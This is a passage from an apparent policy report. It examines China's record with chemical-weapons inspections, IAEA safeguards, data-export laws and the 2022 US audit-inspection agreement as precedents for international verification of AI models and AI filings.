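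The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also affects ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make them. China has more of these factories than any other member. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 1,450 plant sites in that year's declaration. Of these, 1,390 exceeded the thresholds for inspection, about 28 per cent of the total for all member states.

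### From a factory's report to an inspection

Making the weedkiller glufosinate produces two chemicals that China classes as possible weapons precursors. The State Council's *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995) require a factory to get a special permit to make them. This permit is a licence in the full legal sense, unlike an AI filing. A company that builds a plant for less sensitive organic chemicals only has to file with the provincial authorities before production starts. The Chinese text calls this *beian*, the word the CAC later used for algorithm filings.

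Every year the factory also reports what it has made. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set out the current procedure in trial work rules, which ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025) dates to 19 February 2025:

1. By 30 November, the ministry's office for the Convention sends out a notice asking for the year's production figures. A separate notice in June asks for the next year's plans.
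2. The factory has 35 working days to enter its figures in an online system and send stamped copies to the authorities.
3. City officials check the figures and can have someone visit the factory. Provincial officials compare them with earlier years, similar companies and the factory's permits.
4. The national office compiles the data, obtains approval and sends a national declaration to the OPCW through diplomatic channels.

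The factory does not report to the OPCW itself. Even Hong Kong and Macao submit their declarations through the central government.

The OPCW then chooses which declared sites to inspect. It selects plants that handle precursors according to risk and most others at random, weighted to spread inspections across countries. Under implementing rules in force since 2019, the factory must answer the inspectors' questions, show them the areas covered by their mandate and help them take samples. Chinese officials accompany the inspectors. A company that refuses can be fined up to 30,000 yuan, but its permit probably matters more. The company must renew it every five years, and one condition is being able to fulfil the Convention's requirements.

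If the inspection report calls for a change to the declared figures, the company has ten working days to submit a correction through the reporting chain. The same deadline applies when the OPCW queries a figure in a diplomatic note. The OPCW can therefore prompt a correction to China's own records, which no outside body can do with an AI filing.

Chinese officials also practise for international inspections. In August 2016 they rehearsed one at a petrochemical plant in Urumqi, according to the National Office for the Implementation of Chemical Weapons Convention's *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* (2025).

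The total of 710 includes inspections of old Japanese weapons as well as industrial sites. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper reprinted by China Daily, reports 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, Shen (2026) raised the industrial count to more than 540 and said that none had left an outstanding issue. That is China's own account, and routine inspections of declared sites cannot rule out undeclared sites.

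Inspectors also visit only a small share of sites each year. China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) gives a rate of 33 industry inspections a year. With 1,390 sites open to inspection, the average site would be inspected about once every 42 years, although plants that handle precursors would be inspected more often.

### Whether the domestic register came first

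The familiarity claim holds only if domestic record-keeping helped lead China to accept inspection. At first glance, the dates suggest that it did, because China issued its chemical regulations sixteen months before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | China signs the Convention |
| 1994 | The State Council's General Office circulates a plan to prepare for carrying it out |
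| 27 December 1995 | The State Council issues the controlled-chemicals regulations |
| 1996 | China publishes its list of controlled chemicals, and the legislature decides to ratify |
| 10 March 1997 | The chemical industry ministry issues detailed implementing rules |
| 25 April 1997 | China ratifies the Convention |
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention enters into force |

The regulations follow the Convention closely, although they do not mention it and give public safety and environmental protection as their aims. Their first three categories correspond to the Convention's three schedules of chemicals. The fourth covers other organic chemicals but leaves out explosives and pure hydrocarbons, much as the Convention does. That exclusion would be hard to explain if Chinese officials had designed the register only for domestic safety. China had also signed the Convention almost three years before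 the regulations came out, and in 1994 the government issued a notice on preparing for it.

Under Article 53 of the 1997 implementing rules, China was to accept international inspectors once it had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty was in force. China issued the rules seven weeks before both conditions were met.

The international commitment therefore came before the domestic register, although the register was in place by the time the commitment became binding. This is the opposite of the order that would support the familiarity claim. Experience with domestic regulation may still have helped a little. The 1997 rules refer to existing safety rules for dangerous chemicals and to product licences, so officials already had some experience of regulating the industry, though not of collecting data for foreigners.

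This order of events shows that China can build a new reporting system around a treaty when it wants to join one, which is encouraging for AI in one respect. The gaps in the CAC's forms are therefore less of an obstacle than they seem, though the years of filing also give less reason for optimism.

### What China gained and what it resists

The Convention gave China help with chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned on its territory by 1945. According to the foreign ministry's 2023 report, China has found them at more than 120 locations. The Convention obliges Japan to destroy them, and OPCW inspectors monitor the work. Of the 621 inspections that China had received by April 2023, 146 concerned these weapons. Japan has missed four deadlines, and Shen asked for stronger monitoring and verification. Here China wants more foreign inspection on its own soil because the inspectors are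 checking Japan's performance.

The other 475 inspections are better evidence, since they concerned China's own chemical activities. In June 2019 the OPCW also made a technical visit to a small facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which is part of the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences. A government that accepted oversight only from its own officials would not have allowed this, so the strict sovereignty claim is wrong as a general account of Chinese policy.

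China was less comfortable with challenge inspections, which let one member demand a visit to a suspected site in another, whether declared or not. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces China's statements in its entry *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*. When it signed in 1993, China warned against abuse of these inspections. On ratifying, it added that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification that "endangers its sovereignty and security". The statements did not exempt China from accepting challenge inspections, because the Convention does not allow reservations to its articles. But no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, so China's consent to the most intrusive kind of visit went untested.

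China has resisted powers that other members later gave the OPCW. In June 2018 a majority voted to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks. China and 23 other members voted against, and China then opposed the OPCW's budget for five years running because it funded such work in Syria. Shen repeated in 2026 that this work exceeds the Convention's mandate. In its 2025 statement, the Chinese delegation also complained that members now resort to votes too easily, at the expense of consensus. China accepted decisions by a two-thirds vote in WAICO, however, and is probably more willing to accept majority rule where it expects to be in the majority.

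China also tries to limit the burden of routine inspections. In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) asked for fewer repeat visits to plants that handle certain widely used precursors and for a fairer geographical spread of inspections. It also wanted member states to approve any temporary measures by the OPCW's staff. China accepts the inspection system itself, but these changes would reduce the number of inspections in China. The paper also describes a catalogue of around 9,000 organic chemicals that China compiled, cross-checked with the OPCW and published free of charge to help companies declare correctly.

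### Nuclear facilities of China's choosing

China's nuclear inspection duties are much lighter than its chemical ones, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. A country without that status must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that inspectors can verify that none of it goes into weapons. The treaty allows China to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA checks only facilities that China has volunteered.

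China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. A year later, China's delegate offered to place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. He did not say which ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later described the offer as covering China's civilian nuclear facilities, omitting "some", which makes the offer sound broader than it was.

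The IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988 Between the People's Republic of China*, which entered into force on 18 September 1989, turned this offer into a legal commitment. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. By 2004 it had submitted nine facilities for safeguards. Even if inspectors accounted for all the declared material at one of these facilities, they would learn nothing about China's weapons programme or the plants it had not offered.

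China signed an additional protocol in 1998. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) points out that in 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic procedures for one. In other countries, an additional protocol gives the IAEA much more information and access to look for secret nuclear activities. China's mainly covers its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, and helps the agency detect secret programmes in those states rather than in China.

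The nuclear record is therefore weaker evidence against the sovereignty claim than the chemical record. It shows that China will admit inspectors to places it selects, under an agreement it negotiated. China could make a similar offer for AI by letting an international body test a few public chatbots but excluding unreleased models. That would count as a system of checked declarations, but it would miss the models that most worry safety researchers.

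### Whether the same conditions hold for AI models

In both fields, China had at least equal status with other states and helped negotiate the rules. The arrangements also protected confidential information and limited what inspectors could examine. China's complaints at the OPCW suggest that it takes these conditions seriously, though two cases cannot prove that it would refuse inspection if any of them were missing.

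Equal status is possible for AI if American and Chinese developers face the same inspectors and rules. Agreeing on the balance of benefits would be harder. When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, it called for abolishing all export controls inconsistent with the treaty, and it would probably make the same demand about American controls on AI chips. China could also benefit from inspections, because its officials worry about American models, and Beijing might value an inspector's report on an American laboratory more than the secrecy of its own laboratories.

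China could also help write the rules, since no AI inspection treaty exists yet. Keeping them up to date would be harder. Chemical schedules can stay useful for decades, although China argues in its position paper that some already lag behind industrial practice. A threshold for AI models might be obsolete within a year or two, so an inspectorate would need authority to revise it quickly. China's insistence that member states approve even temporary changes would slow revisions, unless the treaty set out a fast procedure.

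Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Under the 1997 chemical rules, inspectors could look at storage areas, pipes and the outside of reactors, and see three years of production records. The rules excluded prices, finances, patents and research data. The current rules no longer contain that list, but it shows that inspectors could confirm what a plant was making without that information. Someone inspecting an AI developer would often need research data, such as training records and internal test results. A model's weights are also far easier to steal than a chemical plant, because anyone who copies the file has the product.

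Dong's cryptographic proofs would ease this problem if they became practical. Until then, test accounts would let inspectors test a model without getting its weights, but would not show them the training records.

The last condition, that inspectors have a limited set of things to check, is the hardest to meet for AI models. Chemical inspectors have lists of substances and thresholds in tonnes. For example, a plant falls into a more closely watched group if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a single organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Governments have no agreed unit for measuring a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer can move a model between data centres without moving any material that an inspector could weigh.

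Large data centres are more like chemical plants than AI models are, since they are fixed, visible and relatively few. Inspecting them is the last step in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and could verify a country's declared chips without examining every model. But a data centre can serve many customers, perhaps including the armed forces, so Beijing would want firm limits on what inspectors could see. The chemical precedent therefore supports checks on declared computing power better than checks on models.

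China has already brought AI into the OPCW's work, though only as a subject for training. In 2025, China and the OPCW held a workshop on AI and chemical safety in Shanghai, with nearly 40 participants from 28 countries. Later that year, the Chinese delegation said it supported the OPCW's "in-depth participation in artificial intelligence governance". In context, the delegation was referring to AI's effect on the chemical weapons treaty, not to inspections of AI developers.

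The CAC holds China's AI filings, but the experience of hosting inspectors is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which compiles the chemical declarations and runs the national office for the Convention. To join a system of AI inspections, Beijing would have to combine the ministry's experience with the CAC's records, or build a new office as it did for chemicals.

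## Chinese records and foreign regulators: the data laws and the 2022 audit agreement

Chemical and nuclear inspectors enter China under agreements that set out what they may see. No such agreement covers the CAC's AI files, so Chinese data and secrecy laws would restrict a foreign request for them, though Chinese authorities can approve exceptions. In 2022, American audit regulators gained access to the papers of Chinese companies listed in the United States, after seeking it for more than a decade.

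### What the data laws forbid

The broadest barrier to foreign governments seeking Chinese records is Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body unless the competent Chinese authority approves. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) points out that the law does not identify this authority. The article makes no exception for harmless data, so it covers routine paperwork as well as secrets. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to five million yuan (Clifford Chance, *PRC Data Security Law a new milestone in data legislation*, 2021), fifty times the maximum fine under the algorithm rules.

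Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties and agreements China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Han Kun takes this to mean a company needs approval only where no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies. The English text on the Cyber Policy Portal looks stricter, because the sentence requiring approval does not mention treaties. The difference would matter little for a register that China had joined, because Beijing could give its approval when it signed.

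Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, repeats the rule for personal information.

The Law on Guarding State Secrets applies to documents based on their content, regardless of who requests them. Nobody may send classified information abroad without authorisation. Since a 2024 revision, government offices must also protect "work secrets", unclassified matters that could cause harm if leaked. The CAC could probably treat its unpublished test questions as work secrets.

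Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, explains that a company must also pass a CAC security assessment before it exports "important data" or large amounts of personal information from China. Under rules from March 2024, the company need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told it to or have published a description that covers the data.

| Rule | What it forbids without approval | Who can approve | Whether it covers an international organisation |
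|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving any data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body | The "competent authority", which the law does not name | Doubtful, unless the organisation has enforcement powers |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | The "competent authority", again unnamed | Doubtful, for the same reason |
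| State secrets law | Sending classified information abroad | The departments responsible under secrecy rules | Yes |
| Data export rules | Sending important data or large amounts of personal information abroad | The CAC | Yes |

Articles 36 and 41 probably would not cover an international body that only collected declarations, because it would be neither a court nor an enforcement agency and would not belong to a foreign state. They would be more likely to cover a body that could punish developers or refuse licences. Chinese companies would still be unwise to rely on this gap, because the secrecy and export rules apply to any recipient abroad.

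### A request for a chatbot's test questions

If a foreign consumer regulator investigating a Chinese chatbot ordered its developer to hand over the test questions from its large-model filing, Article 36 would apply because the questions are data stored in China. It would apply even though the company wrote the questions itself and most of them may be harmless. Article 41 would matter little, since test questions need not contain personal information. The company would need approval to hand the questions over, and if approval were refused, obeying the foreign order would break Chinese law.

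An international safety body without enforcement powers might ask the same company for the same file. Article 36 would probably not apply, and a question bank written by a private company is not automatically a state secret. But the authorities could classify the bank as important data, and its questions about Chinese politics would give them a reason to. The company would almost certainly consult the CAC before sending anything, because it needs the CAC's cooperation to launch its next chatbot.

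The body could also ask the CAC directly, but the CAC has a duty of confidentiality and would need a treaty or a new domestic rule that allowed the disclosure. The CAC could then leave out the political questions and share others, such as those on privacy or medical advice.

The description of a model's training data would be easier to release, because a summary of sources, scale and type need not include personal information. A developer might still worry about competitors, and about copyright owners recognising their work. The law leaves the decision on either document to Chinese authorities, and their handling of audit papers is the best available evidence of how they might decide.

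### Why China withheld the audit papers

Accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. PCAOB inspectors read a firm's audit papers, which record what the auditors checked and why they accepted a company's figures. Dozens of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had registered. Beijing seems to have tolerated their registration, and the dispute was about inspection.

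In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued a rule on secrecy in overseas listings. According to Clifford Chance (2022), the rule required the CSRC's prior approval for sending audit papers containing state secrets abroad and for foreign regulators to inspect Chinese auditors. A year later the PCAOB asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the "Big Four" accounting firms, and the Chinese authorities refused. In 2012 the SEC charged the affiliates with breaking American law by failing to produce documents, and the case ended in a settlement. CorporateTreasurer's *US and China reach audit deal, but limitations apply* reports that firms had held papers back for fear of breaking Chinese law. A Chinese AI developer would be in much the same position if it received a foreign order to hand over its filing.

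China did offer some cooperation. A 2013 agreement gave American regulators access to papers for enforcement cases, except state secrets, but China still refused routine inspections. In 2017 it helped the PCAOB with a trial inspection of one firm, and from 2019 it proposed joint inspections several times, according to Xinhua. By August 2020 the Chinese side was on the fourth version of its proposal, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. Chinese officials said they had never prevented firms from giving papers to foreign regulators, according to Roland (2020), in *Chinese officials say a proposal was sent to US regulators*, but this was true only if the papers went through channels that China approved.

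Han Kun describes the deadlock as a "conflict of sovereignty". The PCAOB wanted to inspect firms in China, either alone or with Chinese officials, while China wanted it to rely entirely on Chinese supervision. China later offered joint inspections, which narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. In December 2021 the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities still insisted on a cooperative agreement and on reviewing the papers before its inspectors saw them. The demand for an agreement was fairly ordinary, since the PCAOB had such agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, according to its report, quoted in Flook (2021), *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. The PCAOB complained that Chinese positions had kept the two sides from completing an agreement or making it work.

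### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, made the consequences of refusal much more serious. The SEC would ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The count started with 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reports that the PCAOB's finding affected more than 160 companies with a combined market value of about $1.5 trillion.

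The CSRC had objected to the bill in 2020 as an attempt to politicise securities regulation. China's position changed within months of the PCAOB's adverse finding in December 2021. In April 2022 the CSRC began helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations. The same month it published draft secrecy rules that dropped the earlier requirements that on-site inspections be carried out mainly by Chinese authorities and that foreign regulators rely on the results.

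The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. They did not publish the text at the time, and they emphasised different things when describing it. The Chinese account below comes from Han Kun and CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), and the American one from Davis Polk, Han Kun and the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022).

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
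|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and audits | The two sides coordinate inspection plans in advance | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting China |
| Audit papers | The PCAOB obtains them through the Chinese regulator | Inspectors see complete papers, with nothing removed |
| Interviews | Chinese officials take part and assist | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone involved in the audit |
| Personal and other restricted data | Special procedures protect it | Inspectors view it under a "view only" procedure, but can keep what they need and pass it to the SEC |

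The CSRC also stressed that the agreement was reciprocal, since it gave Chinese regulators the same right to inspect relevant firms in the United States. The two accounts are mostly compatible. For example, the CSRC could deliver the papers unredacted. The agreement let China present the inspections as cooperation between equals and let the PCAOB tell Congress that it had complete access.

### Inspections in Hong Kong and Shanghai

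The first inspections took place in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, reports that the board sent more than 30 staff there over nine weeks. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong.

The PCAOB deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously closed to it, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. It began with five audits and added three after learning more from the firms. Its staff read thousands of pages, and the Chinese authorities handed over two large batches of documents on time. The CSRC also arranged for witnesses to testify on the dates the PCAOB proposed. China learned only after signing the agreement which firms and audits the PCAOB had chosen, so advance coordination in this round seems to have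 covered practical arrangements, not the selection.

According to the PCAOB, the authorities did not withhold or redact anything. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its adverse finding, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. It had an interest in announcing success, and eight audits are a small sample. But it had picked difficult cases, and its inspectors found numerous potential deficiencies, about as many as in first inspections elsewhere. The access had consequences for Chinese auditors. The PCAOB's inspection reports came out in May 2023, and in March 2024 it penalized three KPMG China partners. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) links to its earlier coverage of both.

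Some American politicians think the PCAOB settled for too little. In a July 2025 letter published by Senator Rick Scott's office, lawmakers complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access and withhold certain categories of information. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would examine suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The clean record of 2022 cannot settle these suspicions, because they concern later conduct and a regulator that expects a test will behave well during it.

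The inspections have continued nonetheless. The PCAOB's 2026 budget kept its work in China and Hong Kong at current levels. In October its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, observed inspectors in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as the first visit to China by a head of the PCAOB. Inspections on the mainland go further than the Hong Kong arrangement because inspectors now work where Chinese data law applies in full.

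### From audit papers to AI filings

China's objection to foreign audit inspectors was negotiable. Beijing had cited sovereignty and state secrets for years, then let a foreign government's regulator choose which cases to inspect and read complete files. That is arguably a larger concession than admitting inspectors from an international body in which China has a vote. But China kept a role at each stage, because the papers passed through the CSRC and Chinese officials took part in interviews.

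The data laws did not prevent any of this, although Article 36 had been in force for almost a year when the two sides signed. Article 177 of China's Securities Law still bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and requires official consent before anyone sends securities documents abroad, but it also lets the CSRC set up cooperation with its foreign counterparts. A treaty on AI could give the CAC a similar basis for sharing files. Under these laws, the information would then go through Chinese officials.

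It is harder to say how much of the change was due to American pressure. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB, 2022). China's trial inspection in 2017 and its later proposals show that it was already willing to allow some access. But it accepted the PCAOB's main conditions only after the countdown to delisting had begun, so the threat probably explains the extent of the access better than it explains China's willingness to talk.

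An AI register would have no obvious equivalent to that threat. Chinese companies had chosen to raise money in the United States and stood to lose their listings. A developer that serves mainly the Chinese public has much less to lose abroad, and a sales ban would not stop foreigners from downloading open-weight models. Governments could require registration for access to their markets, as the IDAIS scientists suggested, but this would work only if Chinese developers could not easily do without those markets.

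Companies can also leave a market to avoid inspection. In a May 2022 speech republished by NetEase, an SEC official doubted that audit papers contained national security material and suggested that companies with sensitive papers could delist voluntarily. Delisting works for investors, who no longer need protection from a company whose shares they cannot buy. A similar exit would defeat the purpose of an AI safety register, because withdrawing from foreign markets does not make a developer's dangerous model safer.

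Audit papers can expose a company's contracts, customers and mistakes, but they do not let anyone reproduce its product, as a copy of a model's weights would. The audit agreement is therefore a poor precedent for handing over weights, but a better one for sharing the documents in a large-model filing, which do not include the weights. An international body's staff could read a training-data description or a set of test questions under a "view only" procedure in Hong Kong or Shanghai, with CAC officials present. They would still need access to the model to measure its dangerous capabilities.
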